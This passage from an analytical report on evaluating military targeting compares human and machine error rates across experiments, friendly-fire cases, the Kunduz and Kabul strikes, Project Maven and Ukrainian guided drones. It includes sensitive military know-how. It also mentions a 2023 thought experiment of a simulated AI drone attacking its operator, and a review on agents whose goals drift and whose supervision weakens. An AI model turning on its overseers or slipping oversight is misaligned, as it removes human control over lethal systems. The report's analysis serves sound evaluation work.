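The results also don't show how well the drones choose targets. Neros won the close-quarters contest with a drone that can "fly itself to an operator-selected target", as the company told Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. Under Directive 3000.09, that would be a semi-autonomous weapon. Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-distance contest and also makes an interceptor drone for Ukraine, said its drones had delivered "precise, autonomous engagement" under heavily contested conditions. Its statement gave no figure for how often they hit the wrong target.

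Jamming can make autonomy more valuable, since a drone that loses its radio link has to finish the attack alone. DroneXL (2026) reported plans to add communications jamming and the loss of satellite navigation to the second Gauntlet. But surviving jamming does not prove a drone is autonomous. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reported that Skycutter's entry in the first Gauntlet can receive its commands through a fibre-optic cable, so a person can keep control when the radio is jammed.

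The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros after the second Gauntlet. Each type flew 81 sorties on average. Even if a type completed 81 independent sorties without a fault, its true fault rate could be 3.6%. At that rate, 14,000 drones flying once each would have about 500 faults.

### What a range leaves out

Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms have no access to test ranges that resemble conditions in the field. Firms that do have access still have to leave out some of the most important parts of war in their tests.

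Civilians are the most obvious omission from test ranges. A trial without them, like the MSTAR tests without non-targets, cannot show how often a drone would attack them. Testers can add remote-controlled cars and heated dummies, but dummies don't run for cover, carry a wounded neighbour or surrender. Actors can do these things if the drone has no warhead and turns away at a safe distance, but the trial then ends before the last few seconds, when a late abort would matter most. LVC testing can simulate civilians for those seconds, if the simulator represents their behaviour well enough.

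Safety rules can also distort the error count. Suppose a drone begins 100 attacks, the safety operator stops eight of them, and the other 92 hit the right target. A report of "no false engagements in 92 attacks" would be true but misleading, because the operator probably stepped in when something looked wrong. If all eight would have hit the wrong target, the error rate is 8%. Testers should publish the interventions and replay the stopped attacks in simulation to estimate how they would have ended.

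Opposing forces on a range often follow a script because testers need fair comparisons, in which two drones face the same decoy at the same point in the trial. But a scripted force will not adapt if a drone always approaches from the west. In free play, the opposing force can change its tactics after each attack, so the results depend more on the skill and imagination of its players. A good programme needs both kinds of trial and should report their results separately.

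Developers also have reasons to avoid finding faults. In June 2023, news outlets reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in an Air Force simulation. The simulation never took place, and the officer who described it said it was a thought experiment. Wood argues that a real result like this would have shown that testing was working, and that public outrage over failures encourages developers to hide them. This is a good argument for tolerating failures in tests, but outsiders can only give developers credit for finding faults if someone publishes those faults.

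### From test results to an assurance case

By the end of testing, a programme may have results from a million simulated missions, several hundred flights and one large exercise. An assurance case connects this evidence to a decision. For the tank-hunting drone, the claim might be that it is fit to attack tanks in open desert by day. The programme would have to explain why the simulator is accurate enough, why the range resembles the desert where the army will fight, and why the software has not changed in any important way since the tests. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests breaking the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

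Armed forces have approved systems without testing them to the required limit. Sparrow and colleagues note that they accept explosive devices after analysis has put the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, far too low to confirm by testing. Engineers understand well what makes explosives go off but know much less about why a neural network misclassifies a tractor, so a similar argument for an autonomous weapon would have weaker support.

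#### The 2026 review of command systems

The argument can also fail when the evidence is sound but concerns a different kind of system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. It covers AI agents in command systems, not weapons. These agents pursue goals over many steps, use software tools and remember earlier work, for example to search intelligence reports and propose options to a commander. The review excludes rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, so its findings do not apply directly to a drone with an image classifier. They could be indirectly relevant if an AI agent helped choose where to send the drone.

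The review found that established tests rely on eight assumptions, and that AI agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | How an AI agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can define the range of possible behaviour | The agent works out its own steps towards a goal |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Connections to other systems stay fixed | The agent can bring in new tools or further agents after certification |
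| Repeated runs give similar results | A small early difference can affect every later step |
| Earlier evidence stays valid | The agent's memory changes even without a software update |
| Objectives stay the same | They may shift under operational pressure |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Some behaviour emerges only when agents work together |
| People can supervise the system | Operators understand less of what it is doing and have less time to step in |

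As a result, completing every required test may not give a programme good grounds to expect the same behaviour in service. Richard and colleagues drew this conclusion from documents and expert interviews. They did not measure how much agents' behaviour in service differs from test results, so the size of the problem remains unknown.

According to the review, testers could still support narrower claims if the necessary methods mature. They could show that an agent is acceptable within a tightly defined mission, or that it reached its answer through sound steps, which they can judge only by examining the whole sequence. They could also show that software enforces certain limits while the agent runs, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. The review does not assess ways to show that people can supervise these systems, although military programmes often promise human oversight.

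Testing cannot remove all uncertainty, so Richard and colleagues propose that approvals have expiry conditions and that a named person or office be responsible for the remaining risk. Someone would then have to withdraw approval if the system or its surroundings had changed too much for the old tests to still apply.

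## How often human operators make targeting errors

Setting a human baseline means measuring how often people attack the wrong thing and how often they let a real target go. In controlled studies, researchers know how many targets and non-targets each person saw, so they can calculate both rates. Soldiers in these studies mostly fired at between a tenth and two-thirds of the figures they should have left alone. Combat records describe real decisions, but they rarely include the people and vehicles that soldiers watched and did not attack, so researchers can't calculate the same rates from them. The records do show where errors begin, often long before anyone looks through a sight.

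### Naming vehicles through a thermal sight

A thermal sight shows heat instead of visible light, so a tank appears as a pattern of hot engine, exhaust and tracks. In *CVIPlus*, Dyer and O'Kane measured how well groups of 24, 35 and 67 American soldiers could name vehicles from such images while studying a computer training program.

The largest group came from a mechanised infantry unit and worked with six vehicles, three of them American. In the first exercise, the soldiers named 78% of vehicles correctly at short range and 65% at long range. They did better with side views (83%) than with front and rear views (60%). After training at short range, they averaged 71% on long-range images. Some confusions persisted, including a few between friendly and enemy vehicles. For example, soldiers mistook the front of a BMP, a Soviet-designed infantry carrier, for an American Bradley.

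As in the radar tests, misnaming a vehicle is not necessarily a false engagement. Every image contained a vehicle, so the study could not measure how often soldiers overlook one. The soldiers also had plenty of time. In the first exercise, they took an average of 23 seconds per image at short range and 32 at long range.

After practice, soldiers' scores on thermal images rose by an average of 34% for the vehicles they had practised on and 6% for others. Gunners will therefore have a different error rate when they face an enemy whose vehicles they have not trained on.

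### Friend or foe

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) tested 12 American military police with M16 rifles on a live-fire range. In each run, ten silhouettes in enemy camouflage and five friendly ones in the standard Army pattern popped up 75 to 200 metres away. The shooters had orders to fire at every enemy on sight and avoid hitting friends. With clear goggles, they fired at 33% of the friendly silhouettes and failed to fire at 10% of the enemy ones. With goggles that let through only 2% of the light, roughly simulating dusk, those figures rose to 68% and 14%.

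Error rates varied widely between shooters. With clear goggles, two of the 12 fired at all five friendly silhouettes and four fired at none, so the 33% average describes few of them.

The 33% is a false positive rate. When the group wore clear goggles, only 16% of the silhouettes they fired at were friendly, because the range had twice as many enemies as friends.

Kogler also gave the same people a simulated identification device. When it identified every friend correctly, they fired at none of them in 180 chances. When it identified only three friends in five and returned "unknown" for the rest, they fired at 15% of friends with clear goggles and 28% with the darkest ones. In the dark they relied more on the device than on their eyes, and some apparently treated "unknown" as "enemy".

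Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues tested 79 male soldiers in virtual reality (*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, 2024). An animated figure walked towards each soldier, who had to decide from its camouflage whether to shoot. The researchers made some figures ambiguous by blending the friendly and enemy patterns. Soldiers received an electric shock for every wrong answer in one session, and only a vibration in the other.

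The soldiers shot 11–12% of friendly figures when the pattern was clear and 27–29% when it was ambiguous. The threat of a shock made no significant difference to these rates. They let 18–36% of clearly marked enemies pass, and 19–23% of ambiguous ones. Ambiguity made the soldiers more willing to shoot, so they shot more friendly figures but did not let more enemies pass.

Judging whether a person is a threat is harder than identifying a camouflage pattern. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 participants faced role players in a close-combat exercise. All 24 shot the armed attacker. Six also shot an unarmed person who acted aggressively, and two shot an unarmed person who was passive, though both role players had instructions to obey every command. Participants wrongly shot in eight of 48 encounters with unarmed people, or 17%. With only 24 participants, the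 true rate of failing to shoot an armed attacker could still be as high as about 12%.

In *Heart rate of fire*, Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024) tested 18 volunteers from the community around an Air Force base with video scenarios on a Marine Corps simulator. The volunteers shot a harmless person in 74 (18%) of the 409 scenarios that included at least one. The share was 25% among those of the 409 scenarios in which they fired at all.

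### Fatigue, lost sleep and time pressure

Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, had 20 trained infantrymen fire at targets that appeared for 0.6 seconds. White lines on each target showed whether to shoot, and the soldiers were supposed to shoot at 80% of them. They took the test once after watching a 49-minute documentary and once, on another day, after spending the same time on a monotonous computer task. They wrongly shot at 32% of the no-shoot targets after the film and 48% after the task. The rate of missed targets hardly changed, at 6% and 7%, and neither did shooting accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect of fatigue.

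The lines were easy to read, so this experiment mainly measured whether soldiers could stop themselves from firing. With so many targets to shoot, pulling the trigger became a habit. The count of wrong shots also includes shots fired in the pauses between targets.

Evidence on how sleep loss affects targeting is mixed and comes from small groups. The review *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* lists an experiment in which 15 soldiers slept two hours a night. After one such night, they made more friend-or-foe errors under a heavy mental load, but their accuracy in hitting enemies did not change significantly. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods* mentions earlier tests in which sleep loss made conventional troops, but not special forces, shoot less accurately.

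In *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance*, Koedijk, Landman and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect of a night without sleep on how well 32 Dutch soldiers cleared virtual rooms. But the soldiers always took the rested test first, so practice may have made up for tiredness in the second. The second test also took place in the morning, when lack of sleep does less harm than at night.

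Under time pressure, officers sometimes shoot a person who is only holding a phone, because if they wait to be certain they may be shot first. *Shoot or Don't Shoot*, a study of police cadets, describes an experiment in which suspects needed 360 milliseconds to raise a gun and fire, while officers already aiming at them needed 380 milliseconds to respond. In a realistic police exercise in *A Reasonable Officer* (Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues, 2022), 20% of officers fired at a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone at them, and 28% either made that error, shot a man who was threatening only himself with a knife, or did both.

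The table brings together the experiments that measured both kinds of error in soldiers or in a military-style exercise.

| People and task | Wrongly fired at | Targets not fired at |
|---|---|---|
| 12 military police, rifle range, clear goggles | 33% | 10% |
| The same, darkest goggles | 68% | 14% |
| 79 soldiers, virtual reality, clear camouflage | 11–12% | 18–36% |
| The same, ambiguous camouflage | 27–29% | 19–23% |
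| 24 participants, role players | 17% | 0% |
| 20 infantrymen, rifle range, after a film | 32% | 6% |
| The same, after a tiring task | 48% | 7% |

Averaging these error rates would not give a general human error rate, because the tasks differ in how long people could look, what they had to recognise and how many of the figures shown were enemies. A human baseline taken from one row therefore depends on the task in that row.

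### Friendly fire

American friendly fire killed 35 American service members and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Kogler. Those deaths were 24% of the 148 US battle deaths, so the commonly quoted share of about a quarter is right. Reported friendly-fire deaths were about 2% of casualties in the two world wars and about 3% in Korea and Vietnam.

Kogler attributes the increase either to deadlier weapons and faster battles or to investigators getting better at finding out who killed whom. Another reason is that Iraqi forces killed few Americans, which makes the 35 deaths a large share of a small total. If Iraqi forces had killed another 1,000, the same 35 deaths would have been 3%. The share therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the enemy was, and it can rise even if soldiers make fewer mistakes.

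Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties (17%) in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to CNA (2018), an American research organisation that works for the Navy and other parts of government. CNA attributes at least ten Marine deaths in the city of Nasiriyah to attacks by American A-10 aircraft, but the official inquiry could not establish how ten of the Marines died, because Iraqi forces were firing at them at the same time. If the 19 include those ten, not counting them as friendly fire would cut the share to 8%.

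Such incidents rarely result from one person misreading one image. Near Basra in 2003, two A-10 pilots noticed orange markings on a convoy and wondered whether they identified friendly vehicles, which they did. The pilots asked their controller, who wrongly told them that no friendly forces were near. This persuaded them that the markings were rockets, and they attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

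*Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014) describes a longer chain of errors. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The crew of a radar aircraft knew that helicopters were in the area but didn't tell the pilots. The helicopters' transponders, which should have identified them by radio, had the wrong settings. Finally, the pilots saw the Black Hawks and mistook them for Soviet-made Hinds, which was the only error in the chain that a recognition test would have covered.

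### Civilian casualties in Afghanistan

CNA's research, much of it by the analyst Larry Lewis, found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In these cases, troops mistook civilians for a military target and attacked them. This was as common a cause as civilians being near a real target, which people often assume explains most civilian deaths.

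Troops who made targeting errors often thought they were defending themselves. In May 2011, American soldiers at a post in Kunar province saw four figures who seemed to be digging on a ridge, near a position the enemy had attacked from before. The soldiers had been attacked every day of the previous week. None of the figures wore the headscarves usual for women, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack. The figures were girls who were cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. One girl died and four were wounded.

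A strike in Uruzgan province in February 2010 shows how an accurate observation can get lost. The crew of a Predator drone watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. An American team on the ground expected an attack, and the crew assumed that the vehicles carried the attackers, although they changed direction several times and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team.

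Specialists watching the same video at another site described the scene as less threatening than the Predator crew did, and correctly reported that children were present. They could reach the ground team only through the crew, and the ground team never learned about the children. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothes, which they correctly took as a sign that women were present.

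### Kunduz, 2015

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The intended target was a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on the US military's list of places not to attack. The military's investigation, released in April 2016, documents the error step by step.

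The error began before take-off. The crew left early because they believed troops on the ground urgently needed help, so they had neither a full briefing nor the no-strike list. Equipment on board then failed, and headquarters could not send them the missing information in flight.

The crew then misidentified the target. After a report of a missile threat, they had moved to a wider orbit, where their sensors were less accurate, and the coordinates they had received for the Taliban building now pointed to an open field. They looked nearby for a large building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft later returned to its original orbit, the coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. The commander on the ground, who could not see the hospital, authorised the attack.

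There were still two chances to stop the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the target building's coordinates. They matched an entry on the no-strike list, but nobody at headquarters noticed in time. Hospital staff telephoned the military during the attack, but the gunship kept firing until the message had passed through several people.

The crew recognised a building but identified the wrong one as the target, and people with access to the right information did not use it or could not pass it on fast enough.

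### Kabul, 2021

The strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces had intelligence that another attack was coming and that it would involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

Drone crews followed one such car for about eight hours after it stopped at a place they associated with the Islamic State. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The observers saw men loading containers and thought the containers held explosives, but they probably held water. When Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his home, the military fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

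The main error was in identification. The observers classified the car correctly, as perfect vehicle-recognition software would have, but they interpreted each ordinary action as a sign of the plot they expected. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated for the Air Force, blamed this confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and found no violation of the law. The observers also missed a chance to abort. Said reported that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although the child was easy to overlook.

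The crews in Kabul, like those in Uruzgan, used the long observation time, which is supposed to make errors less likely, to collect details that seemed to confirm their first guess. Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions before a strike.

### Why combat records do not give an error rate

Both cases became known in detail because reporters or a well-known organisation were at the scene. The Pentagon at first defended the Kabul strike and admitted the error more than two weeks later, after journalists had identified the driver. In the Kunar case, the local police told the soldiers about the girls within an hour. A misidentified family in a remote valley may have nobody who can reach the unit responsible, and the attack will then be recorded as a successful one on fighters.

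An error rate also needs a denominator. Armed forces sometimes publish the number of air strikes, but seldom how often soldiers fired rifles or mortars. Decisions not to fire leave even fewer records. If a crew watches a car for 20 minutes and lets it go, usually nobody finds out whether the people inside were civilians or legitimate targets.

In an invented air campaign where all these numbers are known, crews watch 10,000 vehicles long enough to decide whether to attack, 1,000 of them real targets and 9,000 civilian. They attack 480 of the targets and, by mistake, 20 of the civilian vehicles. The 500 strikes kill 1,000 people, including 60 civilians in the mistaken strikes and 40 bystanders near real targets.

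| What someone might ask | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many strikes hit the wrong vehicle? | 20 of 500 strikes | 4% |
| How many of the dead were misidentified civilians? | 60 of 1,000 deaths | 6% |
| How many civilian deaths came from misidentification? | 60 of 100 civilian deaths | 60% |
| How often did crews misidentify a civilian vehicle? | 20 of 9,000 decisions | 0.2% |

CNA's "about half" measures the same thing as the 60%, while the false positive rate of recognition software corresponds to the 0.2%. Software with a false positive rate of 2% would misidentify civilian vehicles about nine times as often as the crews, but would seem 30 times better than them if its rate were compared with the 60%.

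The example also shows why missed targets are hard to count. The crews did not attack 520 of the real targets. They may have failed to recognise some and deliberately spared others because civilians were close by, and only the first group are recognition errors.

If investigators find only five of the 20 mistaken strikes, the official rate per strike falls from 4% to 1%. Real counts can differ by much more. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported in The New York Times Magazine on 103 air strikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five had killed civilians, whereas the coalition's figures for Iraq implied about one in 157. The journalists' sample came from only a few areas, and neither figure is a rate of misidentification, because both include bystanders near real targets. Even so, if the official figure could be wrong by a factor of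 30, it would be a poor baseline for a machine.

### Which people, and how much stress

Error rates clearly depend on expertise. In the Dutch experiment, 15 special forces operators shot at unarmed people 0.27 times on average, compared with 0.88 times for 17 soldiers from their support units. Koedijk and colleagues did not report how often either group failed to shoot an armed opponent. A machine with an error rate between the two would do better than the support soldiers but worse than the operators, so a claim that it is "better than a human" means little without a description of the people tested.

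But more training does not reduce every kind of error. Among the police officers in *A Reasonable Officer*, each step up in training raised the odds of shooting the man with the knife by 37%, and each year of service raised them by 12%, perhaps because experienced officers thought they saw the danger sooner. Testers therefore can't assume that the most senior people will provide the strictest baseline.

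Targeting in many strikes depends on a team, but the experiments described above tested people one at a time. The video specialists in the Uruzgan case might have scored well in an individual test, yet the strike still went ahead. To test a team, testers would have to include the briefing, the intelligence, the radio links and the person who approves the attack.

Team performance also changes with procedure. From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan told their forces to study normal civilian life in an area before operating there and to plan alternatives to heavy weapons. According to CNA, civilian casualties from international forces fell, with no apparent loss of effectiveness or increase in friendly casualties. CNA attributes this to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. A human baseline from 2008 would therefore have been out of date within a few years, and easier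 for a machine to beat than a later one.

It is uncertain how well laboratory stress represents combat. The electric shocks in the experiment by Cantelon and colleagues raised the soldiers' average heart rate during the shooting task only from 83 to 90 beats per minute, and their anxiety scores stayed in the range for little or no anxiety. At least half of these soldiers had never deployed. In a pilot study for the Dutch test, special forces operators rated their stress at 35 out of 100, about the same as in exercises with aggressive actors and paint ammunition, which also do not put anyone's life at risk.

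Tests also differ from combat in ways other than fear, some of which raise the error rate and some of which lower it. On the ranges, most of the figures were enemies, which encourages people to shoot, while soldiers on patrol mostly meet civilians. Kogler's shooters had three or four seconds for a decision that a drone crew may consider for hours. But the shooters knew exactly what the enemy's camouflage looked like, and nobody had told them beforehand that a particular silhouette was hostile. Nobody knows how much to add to or subtract from a laboratory error rate to get the rate in combat.

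## Direct comparisons of machines and people on the same task

To find out whether people or machines are better at targeting, testers have to give both the same task. Comparing a soldier's error rate on a rifle range with a program's score on radar images shows little. Few testers have published same-task results for targeting. In the best-known comparison, US Army analysts recognised tanks more often than the Pentagon's software did. In Ukraine, drones with machine guidance reportedly hit their targets far more often than drones that pilots steer by hand, but a person still chooses the target. A person and a machine working together can make far fewer false identifications than either would alone, provided the person really checks the machine's answers.

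### What a fair comparison needs

The software and the human operators should see the same scenes through the same sensors. The AI that won the 2020 simulated air combat contest did so partly because it had perfect information about both aircraft. People may also know more than the software, as when a drone crew hears radio reports and remembers what happened in the area the day before. Testers who want to compare recognition alone should withhold such information from the crew. If they want to compare performance on the whole job, they should let the crew use it and give the software every data feed it would have in service.

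People and machines should also have the same time limit, and it should match the time available in a real operation. The soldiers who named vehicles from thermal images averaged 23 to 32 seconds per image. A two-second limit would lower their scores but not affect software that answers in a fraction of a second. Testing at several limits would show at what point the ranking changes.

People and software also need to be tested under the same rules. If people can answer "unsure" but the software has to name a vehicle, the people will probably make fewer false identifications and miss more targets, even if they are no better at recognising vehicles. Testers should decide beforehand how many missed targets are as bad as one false identification, set the software's threshold to match that ratio and tell the people what it is. Otherwise, the error rates may differ only because the two kinds of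 error were weighted differently.

A test report should state how many people took part, how skilled they were and how testers chose the software. Selection can bias the result in either direction, as when testers compare the best of seven programs with the average person, or one early prototype with a hand-picked crew.

Even a fair comparison has limited legal value, because a low average error rate does not make a particular attack lawful. According to the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock question how useful such comparisons are for judging whether targeting is lawful.

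### Maven and the Army's analysts

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to find objects in drone video and satellite images. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that human analysts at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so 60% of the time, falling to 30% on cloudy or snowy days. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites these figures as an example of software failing when conditions differ from its training data. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same 60% and 84%, but for "objects" in general, and notes that the training data emphasised deserts.

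A gap of 24 percentage points is large enough to detect with about 50 tank images per side. The bigger problem is that the reported scores seem to measure only recall. Without the false positive rates, we can't tell who made better decisions overall. Maven might have matched the analysts' 84% at a lower threshold, but with more false identifications. The analysts may also have mistaken more trucks for tanks than Maven did.

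Maven's 30% is for snow and cloud, and there is no matching figure for human analysts. These conditions also make tanks harder for people to see, so comparing Maven's 30% with the analysts' 84% would probably exaggerate the gap.

Two reports of Maven's early performance seem to conflict, but both could be true if they measure different things. A week after combat trials began, its algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, writes that more than half of its early detections were wrong. If some footage shows 100 people and vehicles, for example, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80% of the people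 and vehicles (its recall), but only 44% of its detections are correct (its precision).

*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) includes Manson's account of the software's first deployment, in Somalia. The software assessed each video frame separately, so its markers flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using it. After some adjustments they tried again, and during a live operation the software detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had seen. A system that makes more errors than people can therefore still be useful if it detects some of what they miss.

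The 2024 scores may no longer apply, because developers keep retraining the software. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) recounts that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms were not ready for snow or tanks, and the team had them retrained overnight on new images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages part of the project, now claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven's accuracy has improved to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". Outsiders cannot check this claim, because no newer scores for people and software on the same images appear to be public.

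Other official results concern speed and staffing. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that 20 people using Maven had matched or exceeded the performance of the 2,000-person targeting cell used during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison was about efficiency and does not show which team chose more wrong targets.

Some people who worked on Maven make stronger claims. One told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", according to Kraus, but Maven scored worse than the analysts, at 60% to their 84%. A team member argued that the ten civilians who died in the 2021 Kabul strike would have lived if Maven's work on drone cameras had not been delayed. Software might have alerted the crew to the child in the video, but it probably would not have corrected their misreading of the driver's behaviour.

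### Ukrainian drones with and without machine guidance

Many of Ukraine's attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. With machine guidance, the pilot flies towards the target, identifies it and locks on, then an onboard computer steers the last stretch. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition because a person selects the target.

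CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives success rates for both methods, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The figures are estimates from people with experience of the drones, some of whom sell them, not results from a controlled trial.

| Who steers the last stretch | Success rate | Basis |
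|---|---|---|
| Pilots in general | 10–15% | Interviews with front-line operators |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Interviews with front-line operators |
| Onboard computer, after the pilot confirms the target | 70–80% | CSIS's overall finding |

Elsewhere, CSIS gives a success rate of 10–20% for drones without machine guidance and says that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, but its ranges imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on how skilled the human pilots are.

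Much of the difference may come from the radio link rather than the pilots' skill. According to CSIS, Russian jammers often protect an area of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, hills can block the signal, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late. A drone that has locked on from outside the jammed area no longer needs the link. Trench Art, a newsletter, describes machine guidance mainly as an answer to jamming. Testers could separate steering skill from the effects of jamming by including drones that pilots control through a fibre-optic cable.

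The rates may also have different denominators. Suppose soldiers launch 100 guided drones, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 45 of those hit. The success rate is 75% per lock-on but 45% per launch. The rates depend on what counts as success, too. CSIS writes that guided drones usually hit within a "reasonable radius", while a good pilot may aim for the weakest part of a tank.

Commanders may also assign different targets to autonomous and human-controlled weapons. According to Janes, a Russian security source claimed in September 2026 that most Ukrainian drones attacking targets inside Russia fly autonomously, but that people still control some of those sent against high-value targets. If human operators get the best-defended targets, their hit rate will be lower than the machines' even if they steer just as well.

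Manufacturers' claims about individual products need the same caution. CSIS reports that the ZIR guidance kit can hit targets moving at up to 64 km/h, and the VGI-9 kit targets moving at up to 80 km/h. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said that such drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". The accounts may refer to different products or dates, and a drone that hits a moving truck on a test range may miss one in combat. The highest figure, a success rate above 80% for Ukraine's Hornet drone, comes from a Russian Telegram channel cited in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A Russian source has no product to sell but may want to emphasise the threat, and the figure is hard to assess without the number of attacks.

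#### Why a hit rate does not measure false engagements

A drone's hit rate includes hits on wrong targets, such as a school bus. If pilots choose the wrong target in 5% of 1,000 attacks, they make 50 false engagements. About eight of those will hit if the hit rate is 15%, and about 38 if it is 75%. Better guidance therefore makes the pilots' mistakes deadlier without changing how many they make.

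Guidance can also introduce new errors. Russian developers say their Tyuvik drones can strike on their own after an operator chooses the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. If the tracker in such a drone jumped from an armoured vehicle to a family's car, the drone would make a false engagement even though its operator had chosen a lawful target.

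Choosing a target is harder for software than following one. CSIS reports that AI detects and classifies targets more quickly and accurately than operators, but that its precision drops in real combat and that decoys confuse both AI and operators. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she investigated. The Ukrainian hit rates are therefore weak evidence for letting a drone choose its own targets.

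### Plans by people and by software

The US Air Force has compared people and machines at planning. In an exercise called DASH 3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from seven development teams. The planners had to decide, for example, how a bomber should approach its target and which other aircraft should support it. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that the best machine tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of these plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

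This is a large difference, but the article compares the best machine results with typical human ones. People also had to add the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation did not fully include them. One participating officer described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions", a good starting point for a person to improve.

Earlier exercises had less favourable results. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts DASH 3 with recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. In DASH 2, where developers had two weeks to build their tools, some machine-made plans were unworkable. In another experiment, after a week of coding, the machine made errors that an Air Force colonel described as "on par with human error", Breaking Defense reported. The results depend on the tool and the exercise, and none of them shows how well software distinguishes a tank from a tractor.

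### How two vetoes reduce false identifications

Armed forces that use AI for targeting usually have a person check its answers. Suppose the person and the machine each mistake a protected object, such as an ambulance, for a target 5% of the time. If they err independently and either can veto an attack, both have to be wrong before the ambulance is attacked. The probability is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

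That is a twentieth of the error rate of either alone. But vetoes also stop attacks on real targets. If each wrongly vetoes 10% of these attacks, both approve only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them, so they miss 19% of real targets.

With 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, the machine alone would identify 9 tanks and about 50 other vehicles as targets, a precision of 15%. If the machine and the operator could each veto an attack, about 8 tanks and 2 or 3 other vehicles would remain, a precision of 77%. If either could approve an attack without the other, they would miss only 1% of the tanks but wrongly approve attacks on 9.75% of the other vehicles. The results of a human-machine team therefore depend on whether an attack needs approval from both or from only one.

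If the person always follows the machine, the rate of false identifications returns to 5%. The table shows the results if the person follows it in only some cases and judges the rest independently.

| Cases in which the person simply follows the machine | Protected objects both mistake for targets | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 19% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 10% |

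Following the machine in one case out of five is enough to make false identifications almost five times as common.

Even a careful person may make the same errors as a machine if both use the same images. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, point out that an infrared sensor may not show the coloured markings on a medical building. A person and a program using that image could both miss the red cross. A check that uses other information is more likely to catch the error. In the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, for example, software could have matched the target's coordinates to the no-strike list within a second. Devitt and colleagues propose a network that would give armed forces the locations of protected places and people, and AI that would warn of possible mistakes but that a person could overrule.

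A machine can help even if it is unreliable. In Kogler's rifle-range experiment, a device that identified only three in five friendly silhouettes still more than halved the share that people fired at.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. People may act on its wrong advice, or fail to act because it has given no warning. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

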